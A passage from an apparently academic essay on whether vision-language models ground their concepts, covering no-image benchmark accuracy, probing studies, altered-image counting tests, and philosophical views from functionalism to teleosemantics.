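| MMMU-Pro, 25 | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
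| MMMU-Pro, 25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, 25 | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The average share kept in these nine cases is 63 per cent before the correction and 47 per cent after it. That is well below the headline figure, but still high for a model given no images. On the five-option benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than twice as many questions right as random guessing would.

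The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that a model's accuracy without images was in every case larger than the amount the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added more on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, unless the counts come from a separate run. The paper's finding that medical benchmarks are the most vulnerable may be partly due to VQA-RAD's yes-or-no format, because the uncorrected shares for the three benchmarks in the table, two of them medical or biological, are almost identical on average.

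### What the question gives away

Part of the remaining accuracy comes from ordinary knowledge. A doctor who hears a patient's age and symptoms can often name the likely disease before seeing the scan. Some of the test questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the benchmarks are public. Telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark the questions came from raised its accuracy without images.

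Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from the text alone. They trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

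This model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, and they presumably had not. It could learn which options the question writers tended to make correct. That makes the result useful for the question of grounding. The model has never received an X-ray, so none of its internal states can be tied to the shadows on one, yet its answers would rank it above people who can read X-rays. A benchmark score cannot establish grounding in the images if a system can earn the same score without them.

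The researchers also compared two ways of leaving the image out. In one condition, GPT-5.1 received only the question. In the other, an added instruction told it that the image was missing and that it should make its best guess and give a reason. With the instruction, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks tested. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the instruction in 23, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

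If the model were only choosing the most likely option from the text, it is not obvious why asking it to guess should lower its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model proceeds as if there were an image, it uses patterns in the question that it does not use when asked to guess. That is possible, but the comparison involved only one model and one wording, and the added text changed the task in more than one way. The safer conclusion is that asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without an image.

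### From a missing image to an ignored one

None of this shows that a model ignores an image when it has one, since a model that can answer without the image may still use it. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images.

Their own figures show that the models often use the images. None of the three models in the table had answered any of 428 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images. With the images, they got between 67 and 73 per cent of these questions right, far more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But on the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained after the same test, they scored only between 15 and 23 per cent with the images, which is about what random answers would achieve. A model's use of images in one field is therefore poor evidence that it uses them in another.

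Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect when a model ignores an image by using probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a model's internal states. A probe needs labelled examples, but an answer alone does not show whether the model used the image. The researchers therefore compared each answer with the one the same model gave without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and were worded similarly enough, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image had said that it could not answer or was unsure. They set the remaining cases aside.

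The label "mirage-like" is only a proxy for whether a model ignored the image. Suppose a model detects clear lungs in an X-ray and answers "no" to a question about pneumonia. If it also answers "no" in much the same words without the X-ray, its first answer counts as "mirage-like", even though the model used the image.

To keep the probes from learning the topic or style of a question, the researchers rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the model's behaviour changed with the wording while the image stayed the same. They trained probes on these pairs for two open models, Ovis2.5 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 32 billion. Linear probes on the models' main stream of activity identified the label correctly in 65 to 75 per cent of cases for Ovis and 57 to 72 per cent for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, where chance was 50 per cent. A classifier given only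 the words of the answers was correct in 58 to 67 per cent of cases for Ovis and 45 to 59 per cent for Qwen.

The probes therefore seem to pick up something beyond wording, but the margin is sometimes tiny. On MedXpertQA, the Ovis probe scored 68.0 per cent and the word classifier 66.7, and the matched set contained only 18 examples. On a larger set without close matching, the word classifier beat these linear probes on every benchmark for both models.

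Another kind of probe, which used the difference between a model's internal states with and without the image, did much better. On VQA-RAD it was right 97 per cent of the time for Ovis and 96 per cent for Qwen. But the researchers had called an answer mirage-like because it closely resembled the answer the model gave without the image, and a model that writes two similar answers is likely to have similar internal states while writing them. The probe may therefore only be recovering the rule that produced the labels.

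### Two proposed routes to a mirage

Ben-Levi and colleagues think that mirages arise in two ways. In one, which they call "textual biases", the model works out the answer from the question without engaging with visual information. In the other, "spurious images", it forms internal states like those an image would produce and answers as though it had seen one. The difference matters for grounding because in the second case the model would have a state with visual content, perhaps about a fractured rib, even though no rib in the input had caused it.

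Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. The probes usually worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions reveal little. Another model judged that 98 per cent of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers needed the image, compared with 58 per cent for MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question text raised Ovis's confidence in the correct answer compared with an almost empty prompt:

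PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question, and Q∅ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". A positive value means that the question alone makes the model more confident in the right answer. The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA, but −0.41 for VQA-RAD, where the question made the model less confident. The researchers reason that if the question does not help and the model still answers as if it had seen something, the model may have made up an image.

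That is a plausible guess, but nobody has observed the made-up image. The researchers found no sign of the mirage signal in the parts of the models that process images before the language model receives them. Probes were also no more accurate when trained separately on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that did not. The paper's abstract states that spurious images are present in the model's visual representations, but its conclusion calls the two routes a hypothesis and its limitations section calls the central claim correlational. The missing test is to change the supposed mirage state directly and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Without that test, a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

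### Animals with an extra leg

A more direct way to test whether a model uses an image is to change the image so that the correct answer differs from the one the model would otherwise give. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of familiar animals. After checking the results by hand, they had 68 pictures of five-legged mammals and 23 of three-legged birds. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had.

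The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right 2.12 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

The models did use the picture, since a model has to recognise the animal to answer "four" for a puma and "two" for a chicken. But they based the number of legs on the kind of animal. This gives the right answer for nearly every animal that anyone photographs, so we can see that the answer didn't depend on the legs only when an animal has an unusual number of them.

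The same happened with altered logos, flags and game boards. Average accuracy across seven kinds of task was 17.05 per cent, and about three quarters of the answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge. Removing the background, which held many of the clues to what the subject was, raised accuracy to 38 per cent. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it to about 13 per cent. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

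A small model can count the animals' legs with suitable training, though the other models may simply be unable to count small things. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters that its developers trained specifically to count, got 74 per cent of the animals right. To test whether examples would help GPT-4.1, Vo and colleagues showed it a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then warned it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because most of the test animals had five legs, so "five" would have been a good guess without any counting.

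Newer models have improved unevenly. In the same study, GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly on 85 per cent of the altered boards, about twice the score of the best earlier model, but it was right about only 5 per cent of the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar pattern with different pictures. On counting questions, GPT-5 scored 93.2 per cent with the originals and 15.1 per cent with the altered versions, and 84.5 per cent of its answers to the altered ones matched prior expectations. On industrial images, however, it did better with the altered pictures (85.1 per cent) than with the originals (72.6 per cent). *CounterCount* (2026) extends this kind of test to the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may not be how people use them.

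Vo and colleagues also tested where the information about the extra leg gets lost. They took a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a probe on the output of its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95 per cent accuracy, and a probe on the last layer of the language model reached 89 per cent. The complete model scored 50 per cent, because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. The researchers conclude that the vision encoder detects the leg and the language model overrides it with what it has memorised.

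Memory cannot be the whole explanation, since the same model scored only 66 per cent when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar animal. It is also unclear whether the animal probe learned to detect a fifth leg. The researchers made the five-legged pictures by editing four-legged ones with an image generator, which may leave faint traces wherever it edits, and the probe could have used those traces to separate the two groups.

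## Do functionalist accounts accept correct behaviour as enough?

The vision-language models that miscounted the legs of five-legged animals had made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. Whether those correct answers showed a grasp of how many legs an animal has depends partly on what a concept is. According to functionalism, a state's causal role among inputs, outputs and other states makes it the mental state it is. Most functionalists deny that the right outputs are enough, though critics sometimes interpret functionalism that way. Even behaviourists, who define the mind by behaviour, require more than a good test score.

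### What each view requires

Behaviourism identifies mental states with dispositions to behave. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a disposition roughly as a list of conditionals that state which output the system would give for each input, including inputs it never receives. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, gives the example of an atheist who plays a believer on stage. He says everything a believer would say, but he is still disposed to deny that God exists when he is offstage. By the same reasoning, the cow network trained on images of cows only in pastures lacks the concept of a cow even while it scores 100 per cent, because it would call a cow on a beach a camel.

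Pelczar defends input-output functionalism. This view requires something like a brain, with one surface that receives signals and another that sends them, and it identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with the way the second surface depends on the first. The wiring in between makes no difference. For a labelling network, this is nearly the same as behaviourism. On this view, two networks that would give the same label to every possible image do not differ in their concepts, even if one has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" inside.

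In causal-role functionalism, which Pelczar calls the mainstream version, a system's internal causal organisation matters as well as its behaviour. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* uses a machine that sells Coke for ten cents to illustrate how a role can define a state. In state S₁, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke, while a five-cent coin produces nothing and moves the machine to S₂. In S₂, another five-cent coin produces a Coke and returns the machine to S₁, and a ten-cent coin produces a Coke and five cents change. S₂ is whatever state a five-cent coin leads to from S₁ and in which another five-cent coin produces a Coke, regardless of what that state is made of.

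For mental states, the method is to write down a theory T that relates the states S to inputs I and outputs O, and then replace the name of each state with a variable:

T(S₁ … Sₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)  becomes  ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)

Block uses pain as the example, but the method also works for cows. Suppose the theory is that cows cause the cow state, which causes both the word "cow" and an expectation of milk, and that this expectation makes the system look for an udder. A system then has the cow state if it has a state that is caused by cows and that causes both the word "cow" and a second state, which makes the system look for an udder. A network that only outputs names has no second state, so it does not meet this definition, however accurate it is.

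Much depends on how the theory describes its inputs. Block points out that functionalists who start from common sense describe them as objects near the organism, whereas those who start from scientific psychology may describe them as signals in sensory neurons. A state that responds to green ground does not fit a definition that names cows as the input, but a state with no connection to cows could fit one that names a pattern of pixels. Block accepts that a person's exact functional double, living on a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves like water, might have no beliefs about water. He therefore limits functionalism to "narrow" states, which depend only on what is inside the person. On that version, a state's role doesn't determine its reference, which is the subject of the dispute about grounding.

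Conceptual-role theories say that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Only some count links to the world as part of that role. Without such links, the driving network's two values are indistinguishable, because they are joined by "or" and swapping them changes nothing. The same is true of the digits in a Sudoku, since the rules still hold if all nine exchange names. If the role includes causes in the world, the value that responds to red lights is the red-light value, whatever its designers called it.

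| View | What having the concept depends on | Does a perfect labeller have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviourism | the outputs the system would give for all possible inputs | yes, if the labels would always be right |
| Input-output functionalism | how the output surface depends on the input surface | yes, as far as labelling goes |
| Causal-role functionalism | inputs, outputs and relations among internal states | only if the states behind the labels have the right relations |
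| Conceptual role without links to the world | relations to other concepts | perhaps not, since naming needs few such relations |
| Conceptual role with links to the world | relations to other concepts and to things | only if it has both |

### A table of every possible image

Block's best-known argument against behaviourism, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses a machine that only looks things up. He first states the behaviourist view as generously as he can, as the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. An hour of typed conversation can contain only so many words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a large team could list every one in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations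 that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

Block's imagined machine, known as Blockhead, would reply sensibly to any remark, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often cite Blockhead as a decisive objection to the idea that the right behaviour logically guarantees a mind.

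Block extends the argument to vision by imagining Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures of a given size, so a list could cover them too. This makes it easy to adapt the argument to labelling. An image of 28 × 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

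2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶

Imagine a table that lists every possible image of a given size, with a label that people have written beside each one. They have written "4" beside each image of a four and "none" beside the vast majority, which look like static. The system receives an image, finds its row and prints the label. It would label every image of that size correctly, including digits in unfamiliar handwriting.

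Two images of a four that differ by a single pixel have separate rows in the table, and someone could change one label to "7" without affecting the other. The system never detects a stroke or an angle. Yet the printed label varies perfectly with the presence of a four, so in a minimal sense the table has a state that tracks fours. The table is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that tracking alone gives a system a concept, as well as for behaviourists.

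Nobody could build this table, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's conversation machine would be far larger, with perhaps 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. Behaviourists claim that intelligence is just a certain capacity, so a possible machine with that capacity but no intelligence would refute that claim.

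The argument therefore rules out defining grounding as correct labelling, but it does not make correct labels poor evidence of grounding. No actual network works like the table. A network with a million weights cannot store 10²³⁶ separate answers, so if it labels unfamiliar digits correctly, it must be using some regularity in the images. That regularity may still be the wrong one, as it was for the classifier that detected horses by a copyright tag.

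### Replies to the table

One reply, which Block attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system counts as intelligent only if it also avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. The table would fail this condition. But Block points out that the condition concerns how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main claim. He also objects that the condition is ambiguous. A cleverly shortened version of his machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while people might fail if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

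Another reply is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what a person does. He answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. When we learn this, we stop crediting him with brilliant chess without changing what we mean by intelligence. Block adds that Martians with inner processes quite different from ours could be intelligent, and that his argument excludes only processing as simple as the machine's.

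Pelczar accepts the conclusion that Block finds absurd. In Pelczar's version of the thought experiment, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain and controls the body by wireless signals. Each sheet lists an output for every possible sensory input, along with the number of the sheet to open next. Pelczar says the person keeps the same beliefs if their behaviour and dispositions stay exactly the same.

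Pelczar gives an evolutionary reason for this. Natural selection shaped brains to control behaviour, and it could favour one kind of internal wiring over another mainly through the resulting behaviour. He argues that if evolution selected brains for intelligence, then intelligence is a matter of inputs and outputs. Training selects networks by their outputs in a similar way, and that is how reasoning shortcuts arise. An argument from selection can show that a difference in inner workings did not matter to selection, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether that difference matters to the concepts. Pelczar admits that his argument leaves room for the view that cognition includes how the brain does its job, but he argues that the reasons people have given for that view are inadequate.

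David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson give one such reason. They argue that a lookup system is too static to think, because its responses are already written down and only its place in the list changes. Pelczar replies that this place depends on everything that has happened to the system, so its past does shape its later responses. He also thinks he would still have all his beliefs if a demon had written down every possible state of his brain and moved it from one state to the next.

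Even if Pelczar is right about the spreadsheets, his argument gives little reason to think the digit table has beliefs. He notes that a being controlled by a single sheet could not learn, and the digit table is a single sheet. It also matches a person in only one narrow task, whereas on his theory a system has a person's beliefs only if it matches the whole pattern of that person's inputs and outputs.

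### The case for trusting behaviour

A behavioural test could require much more than correct labels. To pass Harnad's Total Turing Test, a robot would need the full range of human abilities. Besides labelling a cow correctly, it would have to find the animal in a shed, milk it and notice when it was ill.

Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, rejects even this test. He thinks it confuses how we know something has a mind with what having a mind consists in. An electric engine and a petrol engine can produce the same power while working differently inside. He treats behaviour as one kind of evidence about the mind, just as meter readings are evidence in physics.

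In his reply to Searle, Harnad grants that passing the test would not guarantee a mind. But he argues that the robot's states would be more than interpretable as being about cows, because the robot would deal with actual cows exactly as that interpretation requires. He also thinks the best way to find out which of the brain's countless properties matter for reproducing a mind is to see what it takes to do everything a brain can do. Evolution, too, could select only for what organisms did, not directly for minds.

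This is partly a bet that very few radically different designs could pass such a demanding test. In the driving example, the horn ruled out most of the faulty maps, which supports the bet on a small scale. But the brake lights ruled out none, so adding tasks only helps if they use the concepts differently.

Another argument for trusting behaviour is that we already trust it in other people. We decide that a neighbour knows what a cow is without inspecting her brain, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Harnad regards this problem of other minds as unavoidable in research on animals and machines, while Searle says that cognitive science can start from the fact that people think.

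However, we know more about the neighbour than her answers. Her brain is like ours and she learned her words much as we did, so we can infer more from a few correct answers. If she recognises cows in a field, we know from experience with other people that she will recognise one on a beach. We have no such experience with a new network. If we knew only that the neighbour had pressed the correct one of two buttons for a thousand photographs, we might wonder whether her concepts were grounded too.

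Dennett's theory of the intentional stance gives behaviour a larger role. Someone takes this stance when they predict what a system will do by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and needs no special inner ingredient. Pelczar says that interpretivist theories, which assign a system whatever mental states make the best sense of its behaviour, are as liberal as behaviourism about which systems have representations.

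This doesn't commit anyone to saying that the cow network believes there are cows. "It thinks there is a cow" predicts the network's labels only on pastures, while "it thinks there is green ground" predicts them on beaches too. The second description is therefore better by the stance's standard, and it also names the feature that the internal state tracks. But someone who has seen only the training photographs would have no reason to prefer either description, because both predict those labels equally well.

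### Meaning without reference

Language models trained only on text have the opposite problem from the cow network. They relate "cow" to many other words but have never received a picture of a cow. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that such models probably have an important part of what gives human concepts their meaning.

They were answering a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by listening in on two people's conversation. The octopus may learn to use "coconut" correctly, but it could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, because it has no access to the things that words refer to.

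Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference does not determine meaning. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there are no such things. We also understand "postage stamp" although nobody could have considered everything that might count as one. A stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a postage stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on the meanings of "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when they do, as when people began to pay by credit card. Similarly, people can think with the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration, even if they have little idea what these terms ultimately refer to.

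On this view, we find out whether a model has concepts by examining how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill say that the model's training data, architecture and training objective cannot settle the matter. They cite success at tasks as evidence, but they think that meaning consists in the relations between internal states. So on their theory, the lookup table would not count as having concepts just because its outputs were right.

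Piantadosi and Hill also cite evidence that text can supply some of the right relations. One group found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. Another found that a few examples connecting words to colours or other features of the world were enough to align a language model's structure with the world's. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text with working out gravity from the movements of the moon. Human concepts produced the text, so a model may be able to recover something of them from it.

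The cow network does badly by this standard. It can pick out cows, at least on grass, but its state has no relations to anything like milk or calves, so it has only what Harnad called an inert taxonomy. A model that has never received an image might have more of the concept. But the theory still leaves the problem of reference for labelling tasks. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. Reference surely matters for "cow", at least when the task is to identify photographs of cows.

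Inferentialism, another theory of this kind, holds that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* notes that even this theory requires some interaction with things. Saying "this is a cat" has to connect with perceiving a cat and with acting on what one has said. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a different answer from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has long used his name, and that language models may inherit reference in a similar way. The same work reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers who study language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

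If the network's words can inherit their reference from English speakers, "cow" might refer to cows even though the state that produces it tracks grass. This would explain why the network is wrong when it labels an empty meadow "cow". But using the word correctly would then be no evidence about the network's own state.

### Teaching networks and robots to name

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000), in *From robotic toil to symbolic theft*, tested Harnad's proposal with small neural networks. They projected pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, each 50 × 50 pixels, onto a "retina" of 7 × 7 units. According to Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the network had 49 inputs for the retina, six for names, and five hidden units between input and output. It first learned to match each picture to a typical example of its category, then to name the shape. The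 researchers called this "sensorimotor toil" because the network had to learn from the pictures themselves.

In the next stage, called "symbolic theft", the network learned new categories from descriptions such as "square is symmetric" and "rectangle is asymmetric". The new names were meant to inherit a connection to the pictures, as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". Cangelosi and colleagues looked for this connection inside the network as well as in its answers. When a network learns a category, its hidden patterns for members of that category become more alike and move away from its patterns for other things. The researchers analysed which designs and inputs allowed this effect to carry over to the names learned from descriptions.

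The chosen names also show how easily a label can differ from the feature behind it. In ordinary geometry, rectangles are symmetric too. The squares differ from the rectangles in having equal sides, so "equal-sided" would be a more natural name for a state that separated them. The network's answers would count as correct because the experimenters chose to call that feature symmetry.

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) argues that supervised training will never solve the problem, because people choose the examples and supply both the names and the categories. His robots therefore invent their own names and categories. In his colour guessing game, two robots stand at a table with several colour samples. One robot, the speaker, secretly chooses a sample and looks for a category that fits only that sample. If it has none, it creates one around a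 new typical colour. It then says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables. The other robot, the hearer, guesses which sample the word describes and points to it. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker chose.

After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, and the hearer can use the feedback to guess what an unknown word meant. Several agents can take turns using the same robot bodies. In an experiment with 20 agents, the population settled on a shared vocabulary and succeeded almost every time. Agents that practised only telling colours apart also learned to do it, but their categories varied more from agent to agent than those of agents that also talked.

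Steels calls this success the "objective test" of his claim that the agents ground their own symbols. The success is good evidence that each word is connected to something in the samples, since agents without coordinated words would succeed only by chance. But a word need not mean the same thing to both agents. If the red sample is always the darkest one on the table, every game succeeds even when "wabado" means red to the speaker and dark to the hearer. Steels says that the agents' categories become similar but never identical.

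### Who decides what counts as success?

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that the robots' success is not their own, because people defined the aim of the game and programmed the settings that let the robots achieve it. He accepts that the robots model part of what language does, but argues that modelling a function is different from performing it, just as a model of lactation doesn't produce milk.

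Taddeo and Floridi had already proposed a rule to exclude outside help of this kind, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A system that grounds its own symbols may have sensors, algorithms and other abilities, but it may not have built-in meanings or receive any from outside. They examined eight proposed solutions and found that all break this rule. The shape networks break it because the trainer already knows what the names mean. Networks that learn without labels also break it, because they need built-in biases and someone has to check whether the groups they find make sense. This describes the Sudoku system fairly well, since researchers chose the grouping of pictures that matched the shapes of the digits.

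Müller doubts that any system could satisfy this condition. A system that uses meaningful symbols must be able to use them rightly or wrongly, and he thinks this requires goals. But a goal that is built in or supplied from outside violates the condition. A system without goals only responds to its surroundings, as a sunflower turns to the sun, and nothing it does can count as success. Müller applies this argument even to Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. In practice he is close to the functionalists, because he suggests that researchers leave aside the "hard" problem of how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves consciousness, and work on the "easy" one of reproducing what meaning enables a system to do.

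Taddeo and Floridi's condition doesn't address the loophole, because it concerns where a connection came from rather than what the state is connected to. Children learn "cow" from adults who already know the word, and they can still think about cows. A robot could invent a category without help and still track darkness instead of redness. But one of Taddeo and Floridi's objections to Harnad does apply to the loophole. They ask how a system that uses a picture of a white, four-legged horse to stand for all horses could determine that the legs matter and the whiteness doesn't. Nothing in the picture settles this, and neither does a good score if all the horses are white.

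### When would a bad connection show?

Steels gives an everyday example of how such mistakes come to light. If someone asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, both people learn that the bottles can look alike and become more careful about how they identify each. Functionalists can answer the loophole in the same way, by saying that a state connected to the wrong feature will cause a mistake with some other input or in some other task. If it could never cause a mistake, it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

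The reply works well when the system can receive an input in which the intended feature and the proxy don't match. A photo of a cow on a beach shows a cow without green ground, and a picture of an animal with an extra leg shows a number of legs that is not normal for that kind of animal. Behaviourists and input-output functionalists can both use the reply in these cases, because they consider what the system would do with all possible inputs, so they never had to accept that the cow network had the concept of a cow.

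It works less well when no new input would make a difference. The driving network that swaps pedestrians and red lights already labels every possible situation correctly, so the swap shows only if the network also reports its reasons or someone connects its two values to a new rule, such as the ambulance's. An input-output functionalist can't easily appeal to the new rule, because adding it changes how the outputs depend on the inputs and so makes a different system. A causal-role functionalist can appeal to it, since a state's role includes what it would do in combination with other states, but doing so means agreeing with Block that correct outputs are not enough.

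The reply also doesn't help when the system's senses are too limited to separate the two features. A life-sized model of a cow could produce the same pixels as a real one, and a network that labels single photographs would have to give both the same name. A person could tell them apart by walking round the model or touching it, and so could Harnad's robot. The reply is therefore more convincing for systems that can interact with things in many ways than for those that only label images.

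Even when a revealing test exists, someone has to think of it and run it, and for years nobody thought to erase the copyright tag from the horse photographs.

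## What do representationalist accounts require beyond correct labels?

Representationalists hold that the horse classifier's reliance on the tag was a fact about its concepts even before a test exposed it. The hard part is saying which relations to the world give a state its content. A network's "cow" state is related to the animal, the grass, the camera and the person who labelled the photograph. A theory of content has to explain, without relying on an interpreter, why the state would be about one of these and not the others.

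Most current theories combine three requirements for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must use the state because it carries that information, and selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying it. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea contributed to this view, though they disagree about how the requirements fit together.

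### Carrying information

Dretske defined information in terms of probability. A state r carries the information that something is F if

P(F | r) = 1  and  P(F) < 1

In words, F is certain given the state but not without it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense even if nobody counts them.

One unit in the cow network turns on for green ground and makes the last layer output "cow". As before, the training set contains 500 cows on pasture and 500 camels on sand. Half the photographs show a cow, but every photograph that turns the unit on does, so the unit carries the information that there is a cow. By the same calculation, it carries the information that the ground is green. If we add 100 photographs of cows on beaches and 100 of empty meadows, the unit turns on for 600 photographs, of which 500 show a cow. The probability of a cow given the unit falls to about 0.83,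 while the probability of green ground stays at 1. By Dretske's standard, the unit still carries the information that the ground is green, but no longer that there is a cow.

So what the unit carries information about depends on which photographs we count, and nothing inside the network determines which to count. Shea and others use a weaker standard, under which a state carries information about a feature if it changes the probability of that feature. By this standard, the unit carries information about cows even in the larger set, because it raises their probability from 0.5 to 0.83. But it also carries information about rainfall and the season, which affect how green the ground is.

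Dretske's strict standard has a different problem. It doesn't allow information to be false, which is a problem because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. If the unit turns on for an empty meadow, it has not carried false information about a cow, because it carried no information about cows at all. Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, allows that people may say the metal strip in a thermostat "represents" the temperature of the room, but he regards this as a convenient description of a correlation and denies that the strip is literally about anything.

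### Using the information

A state can carry information that makes no difference to what the system does. Suppose the network has another unit that responds to hooves, but the last layer gives it a weight of zero. This unit would indicate cows more reliably than the one that responds to grass, but it would not affect the label. Something similar may have happened in a model that kept answering "four" for five-legged animals, even though a probe of its internal states could tell them from four-legged ones.

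In his later work, Dretske therefore required that the system use the state to control its behaviour because of what the state indicates. One of his examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick and then avoids butterflies that look like it. The bird already had a state that responded to that appearance. The meal connected the state to avoidance because the state indicated something that makes birds sick.

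A bird that avoids harmful butterflies by their markings will also avoid a harmless butterfly with the same markings. To call this a mistake, we need a standard that the bird's internal state can fail to meet. Neither the information that state carries nor how the bird now uses it supplies such a standard.

### A function that a state can fail to perform

Philosophers of biology have a theory of such standards. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so only the pumping explains why there are still hearts. On this theory, pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it, while a heart that pumps silently still does.

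Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on Millikan, Neander and Shea to apply this idea to internal states. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured them for carrying information about edges. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function, and this failure is a misrepresentation.

A state can misrepresent most of the time and still keep its content. A deer that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about predators, but a false alarm does it little harm compared with missing a predator, which can kill it. On this theory, correct labels aren't even necessary for grounding, because a network could have a state with the function of detecting cows and still label them badly.

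Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. They differ over where to look for the function. Neander looks at what the mechanism producing a state responds to, whereas Millikan looks at what the systems using the state need to succeed. Shea asks which information explains the system's success at its tasks, and he accepts learning as well as evolution as a source of functions.

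### What did training select the cow unit to track?

We can follow the effect of training on the weights in the simplest kind of network, which has a single layer, with one weight for each visible feature, and outputs the probability that the photograph shows a cow. After each photograph, standard training changes the weight of feature i by

Δwᵢ = η (y − p) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if not. The label y is 1 if a person labelled the photograph "cow" and 0 if they labelled it "camel", p is the probability that the network gave to "cow", and η is a small number that sets the step size.

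Suppose all 500 cow photographs show green ground but only 300 show horns, and no camel photograph shows either. All the weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5. Averaged over the 1,000 photographs, the first update raises the weight on green ground by 0.25η and the weight on horns by 0.15η. The network comes to rely more on green ground than on horns only because green ground is visible more often.

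The animal affects this formula only through y, the word a person wrote down, and the grass affects it only through xᵢ. The unit's weight would not have changed if the ground had not been green, and it would have gone down if the person had written "camel". The training history therefore supports more than one answer about what the unit is for.

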